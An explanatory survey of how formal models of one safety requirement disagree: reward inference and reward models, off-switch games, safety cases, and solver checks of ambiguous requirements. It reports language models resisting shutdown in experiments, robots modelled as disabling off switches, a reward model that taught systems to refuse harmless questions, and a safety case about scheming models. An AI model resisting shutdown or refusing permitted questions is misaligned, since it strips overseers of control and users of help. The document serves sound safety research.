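For example, suppose a robot in a simulator can cross a wet ramp, where it slips half the time, or take a detour that scores −1. One reward function gives 10 points for a crossing and −10 for a slip, which averages 0. Another gives 0 for both. The ramp is the better choice under either reward. On the real ramp, the robot slips 90% of the time. The ramp now averages 1 − 9 = −8 under the first reward, so the detour is better, but under the second it still scores 0 and remains the better choice. Watching an expert follow the best policy in the simulator can't tell us the two rewards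 apart, however often they repeat it, but asking a person to compare a crossing with a slip would.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. If the data determine only the average reward of each action, the inferred reward could give an action any average in a new environment where that action's outcomes have different probabilities.

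### Same preferences, different reward models

Chatbot developers commonly infer rewards from choices. People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a reward model learns to give the answer they prefer a higher score. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a set of 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes. The models in a set learned from the same data and differed only in the random numbers used in pretraining (the first stage of training, on general text) and in the later training on the task. They did about equally well in testing. On the helpfulness task, the largest models matched people's choices in 69.2% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points.

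The researchers then had each reward model pick the best of 16 new answers. For helpfulness and for summaries of online posts, two models with different pretraining picked different answers more than half the time. Random choices would have differed 94% of the time, and some of the 16 answers were presumably almost equally good, so this alone doesn't show serious disagreement. But models with different pretraining also rated the chosen answers markedly lower than did the model that had picked them. When the researchers trained a system to write summaries that one reward model would score highly, the reward models agreed even less about its output.

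Combining several reward models helped, except when they all made the same error. Averaging cancels independent errors but not shared ones, as *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically.

More recent work finds such differences in newer models, although not every difference in scores matters. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that they gave widely varying scores to one answer about who created Superman. This spread could be harmless, because training on comparisons determines only the differences between the scores of answers to the same question. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to that question would not change their ranking.

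Rankings provide better evidence. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues asked reward models to score every possible one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Google's Gemma ranked versions of "Love" highest, and one built on Meta's Llama ranked versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer trained both on the same preferences. In the researchers' own experiments with identical data and settings, more data narrowed the gap between Gemma and Llama, but closing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons. Even then, a gap remained for reward models built on a third family, Qwen. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also slightly favour text written by the language model they were built on, whatever preference data they were trained on.

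Reward models can also differ on what counts as harmless. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes one harmlessness model that gave positive scores for refusing innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, and a second that gave the same refusals negative scores. The sign of a score can be arbitrary, but systems trained with heavy weight on the first model did learn to refuse such questions. Refusing to discuss yogurt hurts nobody, so the first model is right on a narrow reading of "harmless", just as a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification "the output is in order". That reading is easier to defend when a separate reward covers helpfulness, as one did here, than when harmlessness is the only standard.

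### Is a reward only a training tool?

One can object that a reward function need not formalize the requirement, because its job is to produce a good policy. Knox and colleagues discuss this objection for cars. If the penalty for collisions is as large as it should be, an algorithm that still drives badly may earn the most reward by staying still, and it will then never learn to drive. A reward function that penalizes collisions too lightly might therefore produce a safer car.

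A reward alone does not determine how safe the trained system is. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), two versions of a language model that differed in the final stretch of pretraining learned to find greatest common divisors under the same reward. Both ended up answering about 59% of problems correctly. The reward had nothing to do with refusing requests, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 percentage points in one version and 6.1 in the other.

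But if the reward is only a tool, the requirement has to be written down somewhere else. Krakovna and colleagues did this by scoring their agents with a separate performance function that the agents did not observe. Knox and colleagues recommend defining a true reward first and adding any training aids separately. For example, a designer could start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. Of the ten papers Knox and colleagues studied in depth, eight used training aids, and none of the eight explicitly separated them from the true reward.

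Watching the trained system is not enough to judge its reward function either. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that bad behaviour may come from a bad reward or from training that failed to optimize a good one, and that a test shows only how the system behaves in the test environment. In the ramp example, both rewards would pass a test in the simulator.

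Researchers also use reward models to judge finished systems, although Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) write in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that developers typically treat reward models as "disposable intermediaries". Eisenstein and colleagues scored their trained systems with a larger reward model. They added a different language model as a second judge because the larger reward model had learned from the same data as the smaller ones and might share their errors. A reward model used as a judge formalizes the requirement, so the choice of reward model can change whether a system passes.

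## Why do some models of a shutdown button find it safe and others not?

People who suspect that a system's reward function is wrong will want to be able to switch it off. But a robot that earns points for fetching coffee earns none while it is off, so it has a reason to keep people away from the switch, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. Some researchers have proved that a suitably designed robot would leave its switch alone, and others that it would not. Both results can hold because they rest on different assumptions about the robot, the person and what each of them knows.

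### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave the best-known argument that the switch can be safe. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The robot's aim is to get the person as much value as possible. It doesn't know U, only how likely each value is, but the person does know. The robot has three options:

- Act without asking, which yields E[U], the average of U over its possible values. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
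- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The person then either lets the robot go ahead or switches it off.

A perfectly rational person lets the robot go ahead if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative. Deferring therefore yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. This is never less than U or 0, so its average, E[max(U, 0)], is at least E[U] and at least 0. Deferring is therefore never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative.

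Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 20 = 7. Deferring is worth 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 0 = 9, because the person prevents the loss. The robot leaves the switch working even though it is 90% sure that its action is good.

This advantage depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is certain U is 10 gets 10 whether it acts or defers. The advantage also requires the person's choice to depend on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only 3.5.

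The robot defers only if asking reduces utility by little or nothing. Deferring gains 2 in this example, so the robot would act without asking if asking reduced utility by more than 2. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that if communication reduces utility, a robot with no uncertainty about the person's preferences never defers, even to a rational person.

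Finally, the person has to be the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. If the robot could find out U exactly, this would be worth 9 in the example, which is more than it would get by deferring to anyone who ever makes a mistake.

### A person who makes mistakes

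If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth 9(1 − e) − 2e = 9 − 11e. The robot prefers to act when this is below 7, which happens when e exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18. The step in the original argument where deferring yields max(U, 0) no longer holds, because the person sometimes picks the smaller value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

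*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) calculates the robot's best choice from five numbers: the probability that U is positive, its average when positive, its average when negative, and the probability that the person chooses correctly in each of those two cases. The person's accuracy in each case matters separately. In the example, deferring is never worse than acting if the person's only mistake is to approve bad actions, but it is worse if the person rejects more than 22% of good actions.

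(The printed theorem multiplies the loss from a bad action by the probability that the person chooses correctly, where the proof rightly has the probability of a mistake. Taken literally, the theorem would make deferring to a perfect person worth 7 in the example instead of 9.)

Wängberg and colleagues represent a person who makes a mistake as trying to minimize their own utility. Benavoli and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but their objection does not affect the calculation, because with only two options a mistake always means choosing the worse one.

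The verdict can depend on whether people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Suppose a person errs 19% of the time. If they are equally likely to misjudge good and bad actions, deferring to them is worth 6.91, and the robot acts without deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people err less when the stakes are higher. Under their formula, a person with the same 19% error rate rejects about 20% of good actions and approves about 6% of bad ones. Deferring is then worth 7.04, so the robot defers. Because the overall error rate is the same in both models, knowing it is not enough to choose between them.

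Even if the person never errs, the robot may misunderstand the answer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel. The booking's value to the user is equally likely to be any number from −10 to 90, so on average booking without asking is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant mistakes yes for no and no for yes more than about 1.2% of the time, asking is worth less than booking without asking. Neth adds that the original proof requires a robot that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it.

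### A robot with the wrong reward

In the original argument, U is what the person actually gets, but the robot has to rely on its programmers' estimate of U. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if that estimate is wrong. A robot chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In one robot out of ten, a sign error has turned the second formula into 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 from the second action. Both are more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person recommends.

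When θ is 1, the result is −50. This happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases cannot make up for the loss. Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. The robot is uncertain about θ but not about the formula, so nothing the person does can reveal the error to it.

Carey then adds a fixed rule that makes the robot shut down on command. The person can now recommend the action worth 1 and switch the robot off if it does something else. This yields 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can take a route that prevents the person from using the switch, the faulty robot takes it, and the average is negative again.

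One proposed remedy is to give the robot as much reward for shutting down as it expects from carrying on. Whether the model finds the robot safe then depends on how avoiding the switch slightly changes that reward. The person can still switch the robot off if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly worse off, but the robot will avoid the switch if it gains even slightly by doing so, perhaps by reusing the switch's parts. Carey prefers a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the program contains serious errors.

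### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the person knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, an assistant has obtained code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The table shows the value of running the code in four equally likely cases.

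| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, which gives an average result of 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average is 1.75. The user is rational and wants the same thing as the assistant, but doesn't know U and so cannot choose max(U, 0). If the user could also see what kind of code it was, always asking would be worth 2.

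Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal if the user knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and that never asking is optimal if the assistant knows everything relevant that the user knows. They also give an example in which informing the user makes the assistant ask less rather than more. Letting the assistant send the user more messages can have the same effect, unless the assistant can pass on everything it has observed.

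*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows how private information can lead to an accident. A warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors detect a broken bracket, which makes the action worth −840 to the operator. The operator cannot see the bracket and assumes a 30% chance of a hazard. A safe retrieval would be worth 430, so the operator expects a value of 0.7 · 430 − 0.3 · 840 = 49 and would approve the action if asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would not change the decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

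If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, being asked gives the operator a reason to stop the robot. But Tong's robot can only go ahead or ask. The robot in the original game could also switch itself off, which might have prevented the accident.

### An agent that someone has asked to stop

In Elliott Thornley's 2024 model, which has no person who knows U, an agent can prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone or press it. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions about the agent's preferences, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the proof but adds an earlier step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on would do harm, so an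 agent that cares about the harm may prefer to be off.

With the numbers from the off-switch game, whether this works depends on how often the person errs. Before any request, carrying on is worth 7. If the person errs 10% of the time, a request raises the probability that U is −20 from 10% to 50%, and carrying on is then worth −5. If the person errs 25% of the time, the probability rises only to 25%, and carrying on is still worth 2.5. The break-even error rate is 2/11, as before, because a working switch benefits the agent only if a request would make it prefer to stop. With this addition, Thornley's model can therefore give either verdict.

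Thorstad also criticizes a 2023 model by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. In an unfamiliar situation, every such function that favours shutting down has an equally likely counterpart that favours carrying on. So if there are several ways to carry on, the agent will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that training also shapes behaviour in new situations. For example, a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Only experiments can show how far this holds for requests to shut down.

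*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five standard criteria for accepting human correction in every model of a certain class. The proof leaves open whether some reward function meets them all in a particular model. The paper proposes separate rewards in a strict order of priority, so that no amount of success at the task can compensate for resisting shutdown.

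### One task or several?

These models arguably describe different tasks. A toddler in a car and an engineer supervising a factory robot differ in how often they make mistakes and how much they can see. Once the designers know who will hold the switch, they can measure that person's error rate, find out how much the person can see, and rule out most of the models. Thorstad likewise defines the shutdown problem relative to stated circumstances, because the desirable response to a request may depend on them.

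The purpose of the switch can also rule out a model. Carey describes a shutdown button as a last resort for when every other safeguard has failed. The original game assumes that the robot has the right beliefs about U, so it leaves out the main situation an emergency stop is for. This makes it a mistaken model of an emergency stop, but it may be a reasonable model of an assistant deciding whether to confirm a hotel booking.

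The best reason to treat the models as descriptions of one task is that manufacturers have to choose a robot's design before they know who will use it. The description "the user can switch the robot off" covers both users who err 15% of the time and users who err 20% of the time. Deferring is worth 7.35 with the first group and 6.8 with the second. If the manufacturer's evidence fits both error rates equally well, the two models are equally faithful but imply opposite conclusions about safety. The main variants therefore mostly model different situations, but equally faithful models of the same situation can still disagree.

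Evidence about real systems could favour some formal models over others. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI agents usually have settled goals and lack the uncertainty that makes deferring worthwhile, though it acknowledges rival hypotheses. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which three language models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, kept working through a list of problems in 88% to 95% of runs after a warning that the next request would shut them down. In a follow-up by other researchers, three leading language models stopped resisting entirely once the instructions gave priority to shutdown and explained how to comply. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions, which none of these games includes.

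The models also differ in what they require of the agent. Thornley requires that an agent neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its button. Thorstad drops the second condition, since an agent about to do great harm perhaps should encourage people to stop it. The off-switch game treats acting without asking and disabling the switch as the same move, because the game has only one round and the person has no later chance to intervene. By that standard, the file assistant counts as avoiding shutdown when it runs the older code without asking, even if the user has a working stop button the whole time.

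A car that ignores the toddler's attempt to stop it can be safe if the requirement is that it does what is best for its passenger, but it is unsafe if the requirement is that the passenger can stop it. In the file example, the assistant's choice not to ask is by definition the one with the highest payoff for the user. Garber and colleagues caution that this payoff may not include everything the user wants, so a designer may have good reason to make the assistant ask anyway.

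## Can two safety cases for one system reach opposite conclusions?

In many industries, a manufacturer has to present a safety case before a system goes into service. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and railways, carmakers and AI developers have since adopted it. Two teams with the same system and test results can build safety cases that reach opposite conclusions.

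### From a claim to its evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common safety case structure of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something like a test report, and an argument explains why evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. For a delivery robot, the top claim might be that it is "acceptably safe in this hospital's corridors". The engineers list hazards, such as hitting someone or blocking a fire exit, and claim that each is sufficiently unlikely. They might support the claim about hitting someone with brake test results and a proof that the robot keeps its distance.

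A proof is one piece of evidence among several, and its value depends on how good the underlying requirement is. Rushby writes in *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009) that wrong requirements seem to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems.

Whether a system meets a safety limit can depend on what engineers count as one hazard. In Rushby's explanation of a common limit for commercial aircraft, a fleet of 100 aircraft flies about ten million hours over its lifetime. If there are 100 potentially catastrophic failures and none should be expected in that time, each may happen at most once in a billion hours. Suppose one team lists loss of control through a sensor fault and loss of control through a software fault separately, and estimates each at 0.8 per billion hours, so both meet the limit. Another team lists "loss of control" as a single failure, gets 1.6 per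 billion hours and rejects the same aircraft.

Engineers have to model how a hazard leads to harm. ISO 21448, an international standard for car functions that can be dangerous even when nothing is broken, gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes for no reason and causes a rear-end collision. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple model that counts every needless braking as a collision. A refined model multiplies the rate of needless braking by the probabilities that the situation is dangerous, that nobody can avoid the collision and that it is severe. Suppose the limit is one collision per million miles and the car brakes needlessly every 500,000 miles. The car fails under the simple model. If one needless braking in ten causes a collision, the refined model gives one collision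 every five million miles, so the car passes. The refined model is more realistic, but only if the engineers can justify the one-in-ten figure, which may depend on the system itself.

Finally, they have to combine their confidence in separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two tests each justify 90% confidence. If the claim depends on both being right and their errors are independent, confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If either is enough, it is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%. The structure of the argument should show whether both are needed. Independence is harder to establish, and if the two tests always fail together, the 99% falls to 90%. With a threshold of 95%, the verdict then depends on whether the errors are assumed to be independent.

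### One million miles without a failure

Suppose a driverless car has covered one million miles without a failure, and its safety case requires 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one per million miles. If the true rate is a constant r failures per million miles, the chance of no failures in that distance is e<sup>−r</sup>. To turn this into confidence about r, a statistician needs a prior, which is an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test.

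A flat prior gives every rate the same weight. After the test, the weight of each rate is proportional to e<sup>−r</sup>, and the share of the total weight on rates below 1 is 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 63%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives each rate a weight proportional to 1/√r, so low rates count for more. After the same test, the share below 1 is about 84%. The safety case with the Jeffreys prior passes and the one with the flat prior fails.

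Each prior has a reasonable defence. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior because someone with no prior knowledge has no reason to favour low rates. But a prior that is flat for failures per mile is not flat for miles per failure, so the conclusions depend on which quantity the statistician chooses. The Jeffreys prior avoids this problem because it leads to the same conclusions either way. If the safety case gives no other information about the car, a reader can't rule out either prior.

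More driving would end this particular dispute. The Jeffreys prior reaches 80% after 0.82 million miles and the flat prior after 1.61 million, so the verdicts differ only between those distances. They also depend on the confidence threshold, which ISO 21448 does not prescribe. Betschinske and colleagues give the confidence level in the standard's worked example as 67%, although their calculation that 99% would require 4.6 times the distance fits 63%. With a 63% threshold, one million miles would be just enough even with the flat prior.

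### Assuming the worst

Conservative Bayesian inference does not require a complete prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that engineers can rarely justify one, and that any details they add for mathematical convenience may make the result too optimistic. Their method needs only beliefs that the engineers can defend, such as "we are 50% confident that the car meets its design goal". Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

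In the million-mile example, let the design goal be at most 0.01 failures per million miles. The worst prior puts 50% of the probability exactly at 0.01 and the other 50% just above 1, where the car violates the claim but is as hard as possible to tell from a good one. A clean record has a 99% chance at the lower rate and a 37% chance at the higher one. Confidence in the claim is therefore

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.37) ≈ 73%.

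Every other prior that fits the engineers' statement gives a result at least this high. If they were 70% confident in the goal before the test, the result would be 86%.

| Prior | Confidence after 1 million miles | Verdict at 80% | Clean miles needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 63% | fail | 1.61 million |
| Jeffreys | 84% | pass | 0.82 million |
| Worst case, 50% confident in the goal | 73% | fail | 1.40 million |
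| Worst case, 70% confident in the goal | 86% | pass | 0.54 million |

The dispute is now about whether the engineers were justified in being 50% or 70% confident before the test, rather than about the shape of a curve. This is progress because they can support such a figure with evidence, such as how often similar systems met their goals. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the method as one way to support a claim about a vehicle's failure rate.

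Zhao and colleagues calculate how far cars must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A standard statistical test requires 275 million miles. Their method requires 69 million if the engineers are already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if they are only 10% confident. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the engineers state only how confident they are that the cars meet that goal. The method requires far more driving if there are fatal accidents. In an example with 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles, compared with about 6.4 billion for either the flat or the Jeffreys prior.

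A software update can also mean repeating much of the testing. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the engineers are 80% confident that the new one is at least as safe. The new version then needs about 170 million miles of its own. It needs more than the old one did because the engineers have no separate 90% confidence in its design.

Which prior is the worst case also depends on the question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence that the failure rate is below a limit is generally not the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other can make a supposedly cautious safety case too optimistic.

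### Adding up confidence

Most safety cases include evidence other than failure counts, such as design reviews, proofs and expert opinions. Researchers have proposed formulas that turn ratings of this evidence into one figure for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then varied them to look for implausible results. They found counterexamples to nine of the techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had one that was unsuitable for variation.

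In one counterexample, a system has 21 hazards. The evidence that engineers have eliminated the twentieth is very poor, rated 0.05 for "sufficient" and 0.90 for "insufficient". The evidence that they have eliminated the others is fairly good. The technique accepts a safety case if the sufficiency of the whole argument exceeds the remaining uncertainty. Graydon and Holloway then merged the first 19 hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it.

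| List of hazards | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 separate hazards | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 | acceptable |
| First 19 merged into one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 | unacceptable |

Equal weights may explain the result, since splitting one well-controlled hazard into 19 then counts it 19 times. The safety case with 21 hazards is the mistaken one here, because good evidence about 19 hazards doesn't justify ignoring another that is probably still present.

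Six of the techniques let good evidence hide missing or contrary evidence in this way, and three were sensitive to how engineers group hazards. Other counterexamples were specific to one technique. One formula treats the frequency and severity of failures separately. It gave the same rating to a system whose worst failure is among its rarest and to one whose worst failure is its most common, although their risks differ by a factor of about a million. With another, when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only from 90% to 86%.

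These cases are constructed, so they don't show how often the techniques mislead engineers in practice. Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique could be useful despite occasional absurd results, but they put the burden of proof on its proponents. They found no strong evidence that any of the twelve techniques was reliable enough for deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

### Arguing about doubts

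In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) want engineers to resolve doubts explicitly before they estimate any probabilities. In their approach, Assurance 2.0, reviewers first check that each step of the argument is logically sound. They then search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim or step might be wrong. The engineers must refute each defeater or show that the remaining risk is negligible.

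This procedure would stop at the twentieth hazard in the system with 21 hazards, because the poor evidence is a defeater that no amount of good evidence about other hazards can refute. Merging those hazards would not change this.

Bloomfield and Rushby previously recommended multiplying the confidence in all the parts of an argument, or adding up the doubts, but they no longer recommend either for general use. With ten parts at 95% confidence each, multiplying gives an overall confidence of 60%, and adding the doubts gives 50%. The figure keeps falling as the argument grows, even when the new parts are meant to strengthen it. Their new method uses different formulas depending on why a claim has several parts, for example because they cover different situations or because they support the same conclusion in different ways.

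They still see a use for numbers, such as deciding how much testing a less dangerous component needs. Words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. But before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers were seriously worried about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold.

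Recording doubts explicitly makes a disagreement visible, but it doesn't guarantee a single verdict. In the million-mile example, two teams could both record the choice of prior as a doubt and still disagree about whether that doubt is negligible. The approach also depends on reviewers finding the important doubts.

### Do reviewers find the same faults?

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues report that two of them independently looked for faulty reasoning in three published safety cases. Two of the cases concerned European air traffic, and the third concerned a store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay. The two reviewers then compared notes and agreed on a combined list. The number of fallacies they both found can be calculated from the other figures.

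| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Combined list | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vertical distances between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste store | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Air traffic across all of Europe | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The two reviewers thus had only 8 of the 45 faults (18%) in common. Part of the disagreement comes from one faulty inference that the first safety case repeats many times. Reviewer A stopped marking it after a few instances, while reviewer B marked every one. But counting it once does not raise agreement, because the reviewers then share only 1 of the 15 faults in that safety case. Each reviewer also marked two passages in that case as ambiguous or misleading, and they chose different passages.

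The two reviewers agreed more about the overall quality of the arguments. Both found the waste store's safety case the most convincing, and they later settled which of their objections were valid. The study was not designed to measure consistency, and two people are too few to estimate how often professional reviewers disagree. But the results suggest that one reviewer can miss much of what another would object to.

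Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment by Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski that used more people but simpler material. Thirty-one master's students rated, on a five-point scale, how strongly given premises supported a conclusion. When the same student rated the same step twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the kind of argument. Some disagreement between reviewers may therefore arise because each person rates inconsistently, at least among students.

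Reviewing whole safety cases is harder. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that reviewers may focus on presentation instead of the argument's content, and that authors may wrongly assume reviewers know the system as well as they do.

### Safety cases for advanced AI

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies. AI makes several of the choices in a safety case harder. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and that two teams may mean different things by a "robustness claim". Developers may argue that a system is no worse than some baseline when there is no agreed correct answer to test against. Suppose a system for checking applications makes errors in 3% of cases, the staff it replaces in 5% and the older software in 2%. The system passes if the baseline is the staff but fails if it is the software.

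Feakins and colleagues criticize AI developers for arguing mainly from tests of a finished model. In aviation, they write, engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, and tests are only one part of the argument. They want developers to identify hazards and set an acceptable level of risk before building the safety case. A reviewer who shares this view could reject a safety case that another reviewer accepts because of its test results.

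The clearest example of such a disagreement concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model from Google DeepMind. The company published a safety case for the claim that the model cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm, such a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and awareness of its own situation.
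- Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months assessing DeepMind's scheming inability safety case, using Assurance 2.0. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, but find that it leaves important terms unclear. It does not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. It does not specify whether "the model" includes tools, long-term memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a few research teams or by a company of about 185,000 people that runs Search and Android.

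The reviewers also dispute the need for exceptional stealth. Ordinary oversight failed to stop two faulty software releases that nobody was trying to hide. In 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after a faulty release.

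These cases weaken the first part of the argument but don't refute it. Both were accidents, and a model causing such damage deliberately might still have to make its change look innocent. But that may require much less stealth than the most skilled humans have. The Knight Capital loss also falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so whether it counts as a counterexample depends on the definition missing from the safety case.

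The review team developed three "counter-cases", structured arguments against the original safety case. These do not establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used its safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. Two team members tried to calculate how strongly the test results supported the company's claims. They found that the exercise made them examine the evidence more carefully, but the resulting numbers were not directly useful.

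## How can software find out that a requirement has several readings?

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found its undefined terms by reading it closely. When engineers can write a requirement as a formula, software can do part of that work. It collects several formalizations of the same sentence and searches for witnesses, which are cases that satisfy one formalization but not another.

### Two queries for a solver

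A dialysis machine cleans a patient's blood with the help of a fluid whose temperature must be "within 33 to 40°C". The phrase leaves open whether the endpoints count. Let T be the temperature, and suppose two engineers write different formulas:

- A: 33 ≤ T ≤ 40
- B: 33 < T < 40

An SMT solver compares them by answering two queries, in which C stands for background facts such as "flow rates are never negative":

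- C ∧ A ∧ ¬B: is there a situation that A allows and B forbids? Yes, T = 33 is one and T = 40 is another.
- C ∧ B ∧ ¬A: is there a situation that B allows and A forbids? No.

Each solution is a witness, a case where the two formulas disagree. If neither query has a solution, the formulas are equivalent, and if both have one, neither formula implies the other. Here only the first query has solutions, so B is stronger than A. A third reading, 33 < T ≤ 40, differs from A at 33 degrees and from B at 40.

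The formulas must use the same variable names, because a solver treats "T" in one formula and "fluid_temp" in another as different variables even when they refer to the same thing. The comparison also depends on the background facts. If these rule out negative flow rates, two formulas that differ only at those rates count as equivalent.

### Sixty-four dialysis requirements

A language model generates text partly at random, so it may write different formulas when given the same sentence several times. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) uses this variation to look for ambiguity. Its tool, VERIMED, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five formulas for each of 64 safety requirements from a published case study of a dialysis machine. A solver then compared each requirement's formulas in pairs, and for 12 of the 64 requirements (18.8%) they were not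 all equivalent.

Range endpoints were a recurring cause. One requirement sets the limit for air in the blood line at 0.2 mL for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min", and the next sets it at 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min". If both ranges include 200, the limit at that flow must be both 0.2 and 0.3 mL, so the two formulas together rule out a flow of exactly 200. Checking whether all the requirements can hold together would not reveal the problem, because they can at other flows.

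VERIMED gives the witnesses to the language model, which rewrites the sentence. The tool then samples five new formulas and repeats this until all five agree. It reached agreement on all 12 requirements.

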